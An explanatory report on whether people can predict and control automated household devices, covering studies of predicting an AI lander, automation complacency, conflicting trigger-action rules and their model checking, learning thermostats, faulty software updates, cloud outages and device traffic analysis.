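Students predicted the human pilot better than the AI in every comparison. Knowing who was flying made no clear difference, so the researchers attribute the gap to the way the AI flew. The human tended to steady the ship over the middle of the screen and then descend, while the AI often came down outside the flags and slid along the ground to the landing pad.

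The students correctly predicted the outcome of about 58% of the AI's landings. Guessing "success" every time would have scored 60%. The students had no feedback from which to learn how often landings succeeded, but it is still striking that they did no better than this after watching at least half of each flight.

The students could not intervene, but their scores suggest what would happen if they could. Someone as accurate as the students who knew who was flying might supervise 100 of the AI's landings and abort every one they expected to fail. They would prevent about 22 of the 40 failures but also interrupt about 23 of the 60 good landings, so more than half of their interventions would do harm. With the human pilot, they would prevent about 26 failures and interrupt 18 good landings.

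The students also didn't notice the gap, estimating that they had predicted the AI and the human about equally well. Students who were better at landing the ship themselves were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. This is a problem for control because people who don't realise their predictions are poor have little reason to ask for a better display or a lower-risk device.

The experiment used students, one unfamiliar game and a small neural network trained by trial and error, which is very different from a boiler schedule or a current language model. The students got no feedback, so the experiment measured first impressions, whereas an owner finds out every morning whether the house is warm. Kandul and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people predicted image-recognition software well and AI players of strategy games poorly, so the size of the gap probably depends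 on the task. Schuff and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how predictable a program felt and how well people predicted it.

### Steady automation and missed failures

One well-known set of experiments seems to show that people supervise a device less well when it behaves steadily. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a study in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored four gauges. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The automation corrected most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks but warned that the automation was not completely reliable.

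For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both arrangements left people an average of 4.5 malfunctions to catch per block, so they differed in the pattern of reliability, not its average level.

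The two groups did not clearly differ in the first ten minutes. In each of the next 11 blocks, people with varying automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used constant automation improved but still did worse than the others. It made no significant difference whether their automation had caught 14 malfunctions or only 9.

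In two experiments with 40 people in total, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. The problem therefore seems to arise when supervision competes with other tasks, as it nearly always does at home.

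These results show that steady performance can stop people from watching, even when the automation misses 7 malfunctions out of 16. They don't show that predictable failures make people careless. Constant automation failed at a predictable rate, but the participants couldn't tell which malfunctions it would miss. In that respect it was like the erratic door lock, and the experiments included nothing like the frost-prone one.

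Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still matter with automation that is at least 99% reliable, which would cover many household devices. That is plausible, but the most reliable automation they tested caught 87.5% of malfunctions. A newer experiment, *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, is consistent with their suggestion. People whose automated aid started out 90% reliable needed a larger drop in its reliability before they reported a failure.

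Making devices less reliable would be a poor remedy for inattention. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if designers raise its failure rate to keep them alert, and most people would return an oven designed this way. It makes more sense to tell owners when a device is likely to fail, and not to rely on them to catch failures that nobody can foresee.

### Predicting each other

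When a person and a machine share a task, the machine also has to predict what the person will do. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues treat mutual predictability as a requirement for coordination. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues similarly hold that joint activity depends on the participants being able to predict each other's attitudes and actions.

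Suppose a heating controller has learned that the house is empty on weekdays. One Tuesday, when the owner is in bed with flu, it lets the temperature fall to 16 °C. The owner could have predicted the drop in temperature, but the controller could not have predicted the flu. An "I'm at home" button would help by making the owner more predictable to the controller.

A controller that keeps adjusting to its owner's habits may get better at predicting the owner while becoming harder for the owner to predict. If the owner reacts by changing the settings more often, the controller's forecasts get worse as well.

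Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, propose designing robots as teammates that depend on people and on which people depend. *Coactive Design* sets out three requirements for this, which correspond roughly to the steps of supervision:

| Requirement | Meaning for a connected oven | Steps it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The owner knows when it will heat up and how hot it will get | Forming an expectation |
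| Observability | The owner can see that it is on, why, and what it will do next | Watching, noticing and deciding |
| Directability | The owner can switch it off or change its settings, including from a distance | Acting |

Strength in one of these can partly make up for weakness in another. An oven that sometimes starts unexpectedly is less of a problem if it sounds a loud chime and has an off button at the front. But observability helps little if the owner doesn't know what to expect, as the "oven on" message showed, and neither observability nor an expectation helps an owner who can't switch the oven off.

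### Control without prediction

People seem to control many things they can't predict. The owner of a robot vacuum may find its route random but can still shut a door to keep it out of the bedroom, press its stop button or pick it up. This suggests, in reply to Kandul and colleagues, that a person can control a device without foreseeing its actions, as long as those actions are limited and can be stopped and reversed.

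The time condition supports this reply. If a device can't do serious harm, its owner doesn't have to step in quickly. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, which also protects people who haven't foreseen the failure. For example, an oven with a thermal cut-out can switch itself off while its owner is in the garden.

But many devices don't fully meet these conditions. It is safe to stop a vacuum at any moment, but stopping the heating in January may freeze the pipes. An owner can turn the temperature back down after an unwanted rise but can't get back the money spent on gas. Small actions can also add up, like the extra degree added every evening by the controller whose maker earned a commission. A stop button also helps only if someone notices the need to press it.

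Relying on limits also requires prediction. An owner who shuts the bedroom door predicts that the vacuum can't open it, and one who relies on the stop button predicts that it will work. These predictions are much easier than forecasting a route, because they are the same in every situation and the owner can test them in a minute. People can therefore have some control without predicting a device's exact actions, but they still need to predict that its limits will hold.

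Quick feedback reduces how much people need to predict. A guest using an unfamiliar shower can turn the tap, feel the water and adjust it again without forecasting the temperature. They still need to know which way is hotter, and the water has to respond quickly. If it takes a minute, they will probably turn the tap too far one way and then too far the other, like Bainbridge's inexperienced operators. A house heats even more slowly, so an owner who sets the target to 25 °C because the room feels cold may find the room far too hot three hours later.

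*Hierarchies of Action Control* (Heinrich, 2026) offers some evidence that even poor predictions help people learn control. Heinrich built a computer model of how people learn to act in a changing environment. The model learned slowly and performed worse than people when it stopped predicting whenever it was very uncertain, but learned about as well as they did when it kept predicting, because it could learn from its errors. The study simulated only one task, in which people act directly rather than supervise a machine, but it suggests that an owner who guesses when the boiler will start, and then checks, will learn to control it sooner than one who only reacts.

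Limits and stop buttons also provide only part of human control, which includes getting the behaviour one wants. An owner can easily stop a vacuum that wanders at random behind a closed door. But if guests are coming at six, the owner also needs to know whether it will have cleaned the hall by then. What a person has to predict depends on what they want from the device:

| What the person wants | What they need to predict |
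|---|---|
| To leave it alone safely | That its limits will hold |
| To stop it | That stopping works and leaves things safe |
| To correct it before it does harm | Enough of its normal behaviour to notice a departure in time |
| To get a result by a certain time | The outcome, and how it responds to instructions |

### People who did not set the device up

A stop button is of little use to people who aren't allowed to press it. Lodgers, guests, children and visiting carers often live or work with connected devices that someone else chose and set up. They may not have the app, know the device's schedule or have permission to change it.

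Suppose a landlord sets a connected front door to lock at 11 p.m. The lock's effect is limited, because the inside handle always opens the door. It is also reversible and stoppable, because the landlord can unlock the door by phone. But a lodger who comes home at 11:10 without a key is stuck outside. The lodger can't give the lock commands, so their only protection is to know when the door will lock and take a key or come home earlier.

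In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI system that takes over a social function should be predictable to the people it governs. They compare it to a legal system, which they think should give people a predictable setting in which to run their own lives, even if some individual decisions are worse as a result. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them.

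If a door lock's software learns the landlord's habits and starts locking at 10:40 on some nights, the landlord may find it more convenient, but the lodger can no longer plan an evening. The lodger also needs a more exact forecast than the landlord, who can open the door by phone and so only needs to know that it will lock some time late in the evening.

A predictable device can still be unfair. Knowing that a lock shuts at eight every evening won't help a lodger whose shift ends at nine. That lodger would also need a key, a code or a say in the schedule. Where the hours are reasonable, a card by the door showing the locking time would give the lodger most of the control they need.

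## How automation rules and learned habits produce surprises

A card by the door that gives the locking time is useful only while that time stays fixed. Owners can also link connected devices with rules, such as one that locks the door when the last phone leaves the house, or let software work out a schedule from their habits. Both methods save effort but can make a device do something that nobody in the house chose or expected.

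### Events and states

A *trigger-action rule* is an instruction of the form "if this happens, do that". IFTTT, short for "if this then that", is a popular online service for writing such rules. Many systems also allow a condition, as in "when the front door opens, if it is after sunset, turn on the hall light".

An *event*, such as the door opening, happens at one moment, while a *state*, such as the door being open, lasts for a while. A rule triggered by an event checks its conditions only at that moment. For example, a rule might turn on the hall light when the door opens after sunset. If someone opens the door five minutes before sunset and leaves it open for fifteen minutes, the light stays off because the sun had not set when the door opened.

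*Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) also distinguishes actions by how they end. Sending an email finishes immediately, and a coffee machine stops by itself when the pot is ready. But a light turned on by a rule stays on until a person or another rule turns it off.

### Three sensible rules

Suppose the owner of a ground-floor flat has a motorised window and a plug-in heater on a connected socket. Over several months, the owner writes three rules:

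1. When away mode starts, close the window.
2. When the window closes, turn the heater on, so that the room warms up again after airing.
3. When the room rises above 23 °C, open the window.

One morning in March, the owner goes to work and leaves the window open. The owner's phone signals that it has left the house, which starts away mode.

| Step | What happens | Window | Heater | Mode | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
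| 0 | The owner is about to leave | Open | Off | Home | 17 °C |
| 1 | Away mode starts | Open | Off | Away | 17 °C |
| 2 | Rule 1 closes the window | Closed | Off | Away | 17 °C |
| 3 | Rule 2 turns the heater on | Closed | On | Away | 17 °C |
| 4 | The heater warms the room | Closed | On | Away | Just over 23 °C |
| 5 | Rule 3 opens the window | Open | On | Away | Just over 23 °C |

The flat is now empty, with an open window and a heater running beneath it. Each rule worked as written, but rule 3 defeated the purpose of rule 1. The room soon cools, but no rule reacts to that, so nothing changes until the owner comes home.

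The owner might add a fourth rule that closes the window when the room falls below 19 °C. The heater then warms the room to 23 °C, the window opens, the room cools below 19 °C, the window closes, and the cycle repeats all day.

### Where the surprises come from

Rule 2 controls only the heater, and rule 3 controls only the window. The heater affects the window only by warming the air between them, so a list of the devices each rule controls would not reveal the link. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes a more dangerous case. One app opens a water valve to feed the fire sprinklers when it detects smoke and heat. Another shuts off the main water supply when a sensor detects a leak. In a fire, the sprinklers wet the floor, the second app treats the water as a leak, and the sprinklers stop.

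The order of messages can also matter. Celik and colleagues describe two apps that react to smoke, one by turning a light on and the other by turning it off. The light ends up on or off depending on which command arrives last, which could change from day to day with the traffic on the home network. Late messages cause similar trouble. If a phone takes ten minutes to report that its owner is home, the away-mode rules keep running during that time.

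Some rules also depend on stored values, such as away mode, that nobody can see by looking round the room. An app can count how often someone has turned on a switch and behave differently once the count passes ten, although the person notices no difference when pressing it. *SHACR* (2026), a framework for resolving conflicts between rules, describes an apartment entrance with three rules, one of which turns on a "virtual flag", a value that exists only in the software. Together the rules leave the apartment unsecured, but no single rule is the immediate cause.

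The owner of the flat wrote all three rules, but in many homes a partner, an installer and several manufacturers' apps also add rules, and voice assistants can now create more from a spoken request. Celik and colleagues checked one group of apps that responded to changes in the home's mode. Some turned off a set of devices, including the security system, smoke detector and heater, while others turned on the television, coffee machine, air conditioner and heater.

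A mode can also change settings when it starts and fail to restore them when it ends. The technology journalist Stacey Higginbotham came home from a holiday in 2015 to find that the lights turned on at about 6 p.m. and again at 7 a.m. for several days. *5 reasons why the 'smart home' is still stupid* (Higginbotham, 2015) attributes this to a link between the Philips Hue lights and a Nest thermostat. The link was meant to turn the lights off when the thermostat went into away mode. But after more than a day away, the thermostat also began turning them on and off at varying times, presumably to make the house look occupied. The system did not restore the original settings when the family returned.

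No screen showed why the lights were coming on. The house also had a Wink hub, an Amazon Echo, several IFTTT rules and other apps that could control devices, so there were many possible causes. Few people own that many systems, but two products were enough to cause this fault. Restoring old settings is also difficult, because if a house-sitter has changed the lighting schedule in the meantime, the software has to choose whose settings to keep.

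### How well people predict rules

In the first of two online studies by Huang and Cakmak, 60 people read rules and said when the action would start and end. When an event triggered a rule to turn on the lights, 56% expected the lights to stay on. When a state triggered it, as in "if it is raining, then turn the lights on", only 33% did. No majority agreed on when a rule would start if it required both rain and a time between 3 and 4 p.m.

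In the second study, 42 people built rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT and then predicted what some ready-made rules would do.

| Task | Correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Get an email if someone is in the house during working hours | 30 of 42 | Leaving out the working hours (8 people) |
| Get an email on days when you reach work by 9:00 | 12 of 42 | Requiring two events at once, arriving and the clock turning 9:00 (21 people) |
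| Keep the heating off unless it is below 40 °F (4 °C) outside | 6 of 42 | Writing no rule to turn it off again (33 people) |
| Predict whether a light rule for arriving home between 6 and 11 p.m. will work for someone who arrives at 5 | 24 of 42 | Expecting the lights to come on at 6 or later (18 people) |

The two-event rule would almost never send an email and would ignore anyone who came in early. The heating mistake is probably the most expensive, because the heating would stay on after the weather warmed up. Huang and Cakmak suggest the interface could offer to create the reversing rule whenever someone writes a rule that needs one.

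"Correct" here means consistent with the logic that Huang and Cakmak assumed. A maker could reasonably build a system that turns the lights off when the rain stops, but some owners would expect them to stay on. Only one participant in either study had used IFTTT before, so the figures come from beginners. Some of these mistakes may disappear after a few weeks with a real heater.

Brackenbury and colleagues, in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), tested whether faults in a rule make its behaviour harder to predict. They sorted faults into ten classes, covering control flow, timing and mistaken expectations, and showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules, half of which were faulty. For most classes, people found it harder to predict correctly what a rule would do when it was faulty.

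Finding a fault after it appears takes time too. In a study that Littman, Ur and Lu worked on, 30 people spent a total of 84 hours debugging rules in a simulated 3-D home, nearly three hours each. A tool that runs through the rules one step at a time, like the table for the flat, may help. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello built one and found that it helped 15 people identify and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms (*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, 2019).

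Better wording also helps somewhat. Zancanaro (2022) found some evidence that people spot unsuitable rules more accurately after reading how the system evaluates them. A second, observational study suggested that writing WHEN for events and WHILE for states helps people distinguish them. The contrast between the words may matter more than either word alone, because *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* found that "if" and "when" did not help non-programmers understand the timing of triggers, and that verb form was also crucial.

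### A thermostat that writes its own schedule

Learning thermostats do not require their owners to write rules. Owners of older programmable thermostats had to enter a schedule, and the US government's ENERGY STAR programme stopped endorsing those devices in 2009, mainly because there was too little evidence that they saved energy (Meier, 2019). The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, builds a schedule from the temperatures people choose and uses a motion sensor to estimate whether anyone is home.

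Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* explains how the older Nest models do this. On the first day, the thermostat adds each temperature someone chooses to the schedule. After about a week it becomes less sensitive and responds only to a pattern of at least two similar changes:

| Similar changes on | Days that change in the schedule |
|---|---|
| Two weekdays in a row | Monday to Friday |
| The same day two weeks in a row | That day every week |
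| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| A weekday and a weekend day in a row | All seven days |

Suppose friends stay over on a Friday and Saturday, and the owner turns the heating up to 23 °C at ten o'clock on both nights. According to this table, the thermostat will then do the same every night of the week. If the friends had come on Saturday and Sunday instead, only the weekend schedule would have changed. An owner who hasn't read Google's help page is unlikely to guess this.

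For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought the first Nest thermostat. Ten households also kept diaries for three weeks. Most people liked the thermostat, largely because it looked good and they could control it by phone. They were less happy with how it learned. One man turned the temperature down for his visiting daughter, who was pregnant and disliked the heat, and the thermostat then kept turning it down by itself. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said.

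The owners also had trouble working out why the thermostat acted as it did. One was working at home when the room reached about 80 °F (27 °C) because the thermostat had treated the house as empty. He turned off the feature responsible but still walked past the sensor every hour for six hours, in case it needed to detect him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. Another owner deleted some temporary changes from the learned schedule, after which the thermostat stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault. A third complained in his diary that following the instructions required trust "perhaps before trust is earned".

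The study lists nine participants who thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought it learned badly. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular hours or a steady temperature. Adaptation therefore seems to work best for people who could easily have written a schedule themselves. They can still mostly predict what the thermostat will do, because the learned schedule resembles the one they would have written. People with irregular routines have more to gain from a thermostat that adapts, but in this study they tended to have more trouble with it. Nearly all the main users were men, and most participants were skilled with technology, so other households may well find such a thermostat harder to understand.

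The owner of a programmable thermostat can predict what it will do by remembering a few times and temperatures. Predicting a learning thermostat requires knowing every adjustment anyone in the house has made, what the motion sensor has detected and how the software combines them. Watching it for longer doesn't necessarily help, because its schedule may change in the meantime. Turning the dial to correct it also adds to the data it learns from.

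The Nest thermostat does save energy, but the savings are hard to attribute to learning. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, which reports a field pilot in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, found significant savings in the average home, with wide variation between homes. But the thermostat also changed how heat pumps cycled on and off, and people chose different temperatures once they had it. Yang and Newman thought savings came largely from owners who watched their energy history and adjusted the settings themselves.

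Owners can regain some ability to predict what the thermostat will do without giving up learning altogether. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* states that learning does not change temperatures the owner has entered in the schedule by hand. Yang and Newman proposed letting people mark a change as an exception, which would have solved the problem of the visiting daughter. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, owners of that model can let it change the schedule automatically and notify them, have it suggest changes for them to accept or reject, or turn learning off. Suggestions seem the best default for most homes, since they save nearly as much work as automatic changes and the owner sees each change before it takes effect. They help owners predict what the thermostat will do only if owners read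 them before accepting.

### Checking rules before they run

Software can check a set of rules for problems before anyone relies on them. One method is *model checking*, which engineers also use on safety-critical software. For the flat with the window and heater, it takes four steps.

The first step is to describe the home as a *state machine*, a list of every state the home can be in and every event that moves it from one state to another. The state here depends on only four facts: whether the window is open, the heater is on, away mode is on and the room is above 23 °C. Each is either true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. Grouping the temperatures into two bands keeps this number small. Celik and colleagues also group values for an app with 45 possible temperatures and 100 levels of power use, which would otherwise have 4,500 states.

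Second, state a property that should always hold, such as "the heater is never on while the window is open". In the notation of temporal logic, this is

*G*(window open → heater off)

where *G* means "at every moment" and the arrow means "implies".

Third, the checker searches for a violation. It starts from the home's present state and follows every event that could happen next, then every event that could happen after those, until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it reports the path that led there, called a *counterexample*. One counterexample here is the March morning in the table. In another, much shorter one, someone turns the heater on by hand while the window is open.

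Fourth, repair the rules. There are two ways into the forbidden state, so the owner needs two new rules:

- When the window opens while the heater is on, turn the heater off.
- When the heater turns on while the window is open, turn the heater off.

On the next March morning, the heater goes off as soon as the window opens. But the empty ground-floor flat still has an open window, because nobody specified that it should be closed. Suppose the owner adds the property "the window is never open in away mode" and a rule that closes the window whenever it opens in that mode. Now the window opens at 23 °C and closes again, which triggers rule 2 and turns the heater back on. The room is already above 23 °C, so it can't *rise* above 23 °C again, and rule 3 never fires. The heater keeps warming an empty, closed room, even though both properties hold except for the moment it takes the new rules to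 act. The owner also needed to specify that the heater should be off in away mode.

### What the checkers found

Celik and colleagues built a model checker called Soteria and used it to test whether 65 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, satisfied 35 properties. Nine apps violated at least one property. All nine came from a community forum, and none of the 35 officially reviewed apps had a violation. The researchers also checked 28 groups of apps that someone might install together and found that three groups violated 11 properties between them. In one group, two officially reviewed apps set the same switch to opposite values when a door sensor opened, a conflict that reviewing each app separately can't catch.

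When the researchers asked forum users about the nine apps, some said the odd behaviour could be useful. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor detected *no* water, which its user wanted because it told him when to water his trees at Christmas. A checker can show an owner what the rules will do, but the owner has to decide whether that behaviour is wrong.

Owners seem to find it easier to state properties, meaning what their homes should always or never do, than to write rules. In *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices to write down such properties, and nearly all of them fitted seven templates, such as "[state] should never be active while [state]". The researchers then asked 78 people to express seven behaviours each, either by writing rules or by filling in the templates. For all 14 behaviours in the study, a larger share of people succeeded with the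 templates.

AutoTap then writes or repairs the rules. A repair has to enforce the property without blocking anything harmless, so a rule that keeps the window shut in the rain must still let it open in the sun. AutoTap produced suitable rules for 157 of the 158 sets of properties that the researchers collected from participants. *TAPFixer*, a later tool, also models delays and physical effects, such as a heater warming a room. In a test on 1,177 rules from home automation apps and 53 properties, it repaired 86.65% of the harmful interactions.

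Checking automation rules takes little computing time. On a 2018 laptop, Soteria needed about 17 seconds to model an app with 180 states and milliseconds to check each property. A maker could therefore repeat the check every time a thermostat learned a new schedule. Getting all the rules into one place is harder. The rules in Higginbotham's house were spread across a hub, a voice assistant, IFTTT, a thermostat and several other apps. If a checker had access to only one of them, any conflict that depended on the others would have gone undetected unless the devices themselves enforced limits while running.

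## Updates, cloud outages and intruders

A rule checker assumes that each device will keep behaving as it did when someone described it to the checker. Events outside the home can change a device's behavior. The manufacturer can update its software, the cloud servers it relies on can fail, or an intruder can take control of it.

### A refrigerator that stopped cooling

An *over-the-air update* is new software that a device downloads through its network connection. On 22 September 2026, three days before the harvest festival of Chuseok, some Samsung refrigerators in South Korea failed after an update through the company's SmartThings platform. Simons (2026) reports in *Samsung accidentally freezes its smart fridges with a software update* that some stopped completely, while the lights or automatic doors on others no longer worked.

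Samsung said it had sent the wrong software to some customers' refrigerators during a test. NewsTomato's *삼성냉장고 업데이트 후 작동 중단…추석 앞두고 ‘날벼락’* (2026) quotes an owner who accepted an update notification and then found that a refrigerator less than a year old was barely cold. Other owners unplugged their refrigerators or switched the circuit breaker off and on, but neither helped. TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix* reports that one owner threw away 20 kg of food and that nobody outside Samsung knew how many homes had the problem. Samsung halted the update, promised free repairs by 24 September and said it was considering compensation for the food.

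A refrigerator is about as predictable as a household device can be. Its owner expects it only to keep food cold and usually has years of evidence that it will, but none of that evidence was about the new software. Asking for the owner's permission didn't help either, because the owner had no way to foresee what the update would do.

Samsung has had similar trouble with other products. Gizmochina (2025) reports that an update disabled many of its soundbars, and Android Authority's *Samsung update failure leaves users without clean clothes* (2026) describes washer-dryers that stopped washing until their owners had reset them several times. These reports rest largely on complaints in online forums, where people rarely post about successful updates. They show that an update can disable an appliance's main function, but not how often that happens.

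### Releasing an update in stages

Makers can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it first on their own test devices, then in a small group of homes, and waiting before sending it to more. If devices in the early group stop responding or their owners complain, the maker halts the rollout.

How large the first group should be depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of homes and the maker picks *n* homes at random, the chance that at least one of them has the fault is

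1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a fault that affects 1 home in 2,000, this gives:

| Homes in the first release | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 6,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

A maker who sees no trouble in 1,000 homes has therefore learned little about this fault. If the update then goes to a million homes, about 500 of them will have the fault.

Even 6,000 homes may be too few, because someone also has to notice the fault and report it. If only one affected owner in four does so, the maker needs about 24,000 homes for the same 95% chance. The reports also have to stand out from ordinary complaints. If one home in 500 complains about something in a normal week, a group of 6,000 produces about 12 complaints anyway, and reports from the three homes with the new fault would be hard to notice. A device that checks its own main function and reports the result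 gives the maker much better evidence than a count of complaints.

The formula assumes that the fault appears while the maker is still watching for it. In January 2016, Nick Bilton reported in *The New York Times* that Nest thermostats had run down their batteries and left homes cold. Nest blamed an update from the month before. A maker that expanded the release from a few homes to all of them within a week would have missed this fault. The early homes also need to resemble the rest, and they won't if the maker tests the update mainly on employees who have the newest model.

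Releasing the update in stages might not have protected the Samsung refrigerators, because the company says the software reached homes by mistake. Devices normally install only software that carries the maker's digital signature, so a maker can guard against such mistakes by signing test versions with a separate key that customers' devices reject. If someone then sends out a test version by mistake, it will not install, and the refrigerators will keep cooling.

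### Going back to the old software

*Rollback* means returning a device to its earlier software. One common design keeps two copies in separate areas of memory, A and B:

1. The device runs from A while it downloads the update into B.
2. It checks the maker's signature and restarts from B.
3. The new software tests the essentials, such as whether it can read the temperature and run the compressor.
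4. If the tests pass, B becomes the normal copy. If they fail, or the software freezes before finishing them, a timer restarts the device from A.

The owner of a refrigerator built this way might notice only a few minutes' silence. Samsung's refrigerators did not recover when their owners turned the power off and on again. TechRadar's *'I'll have to throw away all the holiday food I bought'* reports that engineers would visit customers to apply the fix, and Simons mentions owners who said technicians had replaced the main circuit board. This suggests that the affected refrigerators had no working copy they could return to by themselves.

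Rolling back a faulty update can't undo damage already done, such as food thawing in a freezer. A one-minute test after an update also won't catch a fault that drains a battery over weeks. The old software may contain a security hole that the update closed. Makers sometimes prevent devices from returning to such a version, which protects owners from intruders but leaves fewer versions to restore if the update is faulty.

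### Updates that work as intended

An update can work as its maker planned and still upset an owner's expectations. Android Authority (2025) reported that Samsung began adding advertisements to the screens on some refrigerator doors in September 2025. Samsung presented the advertisements as a feature in its list of changes, and owners could avoid them by picking certain screen themes. The refrigerator cooled as before, so an owner who cared only about the food lost nothing. But the case resembles the heating controller whose maker earned a commission on gas. The owner could predict the appliance well when they bought it, and the maker later found a new way to earn money from it.

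Owners have to adjust even to welcome changes. Samsung announced that an update from September 2026 would bring features of its newer appliances to some existing ones. An owner who uses these features has to learn part of the appliance again.

Refusing all updates would keep a device's behaviour familiar but could leave the household exposed to a dangerous fault. Samsung's *Important Software Update Instructions for Recall of Certain Top-Load Washers* covers US machines from 2021 and 2022 whose control panels could overheat and start a fire. The remedy was a software update, which Samsung told owners to install before using the machine again.

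It therefore makes sense for makers to separate repairs from new features. They could install urgent safety and security repairs promptly, in stages, and let owners accept or postpone everything else. Each update would come with a short description of the changes owners will notice. The soundbar update had no description. A description wouldn't have revealed the fault, since the maker didn't know about it, but it would have helped owners decide whether they needed the update that week.

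### Four services in a row

A device's behaviour can also change when its software stays the same. Many devices send even simple commands through distant servers. Suppose someone lowers the temperature of a connected bed from a phone on the bedside table. The command may depend on the home's broadband, a log-in service, the maker's software and the company that hosts that software. If any of these fails, the bed doesn't respond.

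Engineers call such services a *series*, and multiply their availabilities to find how often the whole chain works. If each of the four is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the chain is available

0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996

of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the owner loses about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single service.

Thirty-five hours of downtime a year could mean just under six minutes a day, which most people would take for a slow app, or a day and a half in one stretch without heating control in January. The second pattern is far worse for an owner and much harder to prepare for.

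The failure at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 followed the second pattern. Amazon Web Services rents out computers and software that many other companies use to run their products. Amazon traced the failure to automated software that maintained the address records of a database service in Virginia. Two copies of this software were running at the same time, and the slower one overwrote the current record with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old record as out of date. Other computers could no longer find the database, although the database had not broken. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the resulting problems lasted about 15 hours in all.

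Eight Sleep sells a mattress system that heats, cools and, in some versions, raises the sleeper. During the outage, owners complained of beds that stayed too hot or got stuck in a raised position. People also lost the use of Ring doorbells and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, and some reported that their morning alarms never sounded. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company later let owners control the bed directly from a phone over Bluetooth.

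No owner could reasonably have predicted that a deleted address record in Virginia would keep a bed hot. The episode also shows a flaw in the calculation above, which treats failures as independent even though products from different makers may depend on the same host. If the four services in a chain always failed together, the owner would lose only about 9 hours a year. But the doorbell, the alarm and the assistant might fail in those same hours, so a household that counts on one to cover for another has less protection than it thinks.

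Owners can't predict when the next outage will come, but they can partly predict its effects by switching off the router for ten minutes and seeing which devices still respond to a button, a dial or a phone in the same room. This test doesn't cover every outage, because some devices behave differently when the home network works and only the maker's servers are down.

### When the service ends for good

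Some cloud outages are permanent. In 2016, Nest shut down the service behind the Revolv hub, a box that had sold for about $300 and let owners control lights and other devices from one app. The hubs were in working order, but they did nothing after the shutdown. Insteon, another smart-home company, switched off its servers in April 2022 without warning customers.

In October 2025, Google stopped supporting the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, including the model that Yang and Newman had studied. The thermostats lost their connection to the app, but owners could still turn the dial and the schedule still ran. Google had announced the date about six months ahead, so owners had time to plan and a thermostat that still heated the house. Revolv owners also had notice, but their hubs stopped working.

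The economics make such endings likely. A buyer usually pays once, but the maker pays for servers every year. In a hypothetical case, a maker that earns $30 on a lamp and spends $3 a year on its connection starts to lose money if the lamp is still in use after ten years. Hackaday's *Why The Smart Home Bubble Popped* also points to the cost of running remote services as a big problem for smart-home companies. It discusses an alternative, Home Assistant, which runs the automation on a computer inside the home, but many people could not set it up or maintain it, even with a ready-made $200 box.

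To predict how long a device will work, a buyer should consider who pays for its servers, and for how long, as well as the hardware. A subscription is annoying, but it gives the maker a reason to keep the service running. A device that can do its main job without servers is an even safer choice.

### Intruders and regular traffic

An intruder who takes over a device may not want its owner to notice. In 2016, the Mirai malware logged in to large numbers of cameras and video recorders with their factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. A camera could do this while still showing its owner the front garden, so it seemed as predictable as ever to an owner who didn't see the traffic it sent.

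Those messages are often very regular. A connected plug has little data to send. It might send the maker a short message every minute to confirm that it is online, and a slightly longer one when someone switches it on. Even if the device encrypts the contents, anyone who can watch the network still sees the size, time and direction of each message.

In *An Analysis of Home IoT Network Traffic and Behaviour* (2018), Amar, Haddadi and colleagues recorded the traffic of common household devices and described general ways to recognise each device's behaviour from that traffic. In *PingPong* (2020), Trimananda and colleagues found that simple sequences of message lengths and directions could identify events such as a bulb turning on. Their tool detected more than 97% of events on average.

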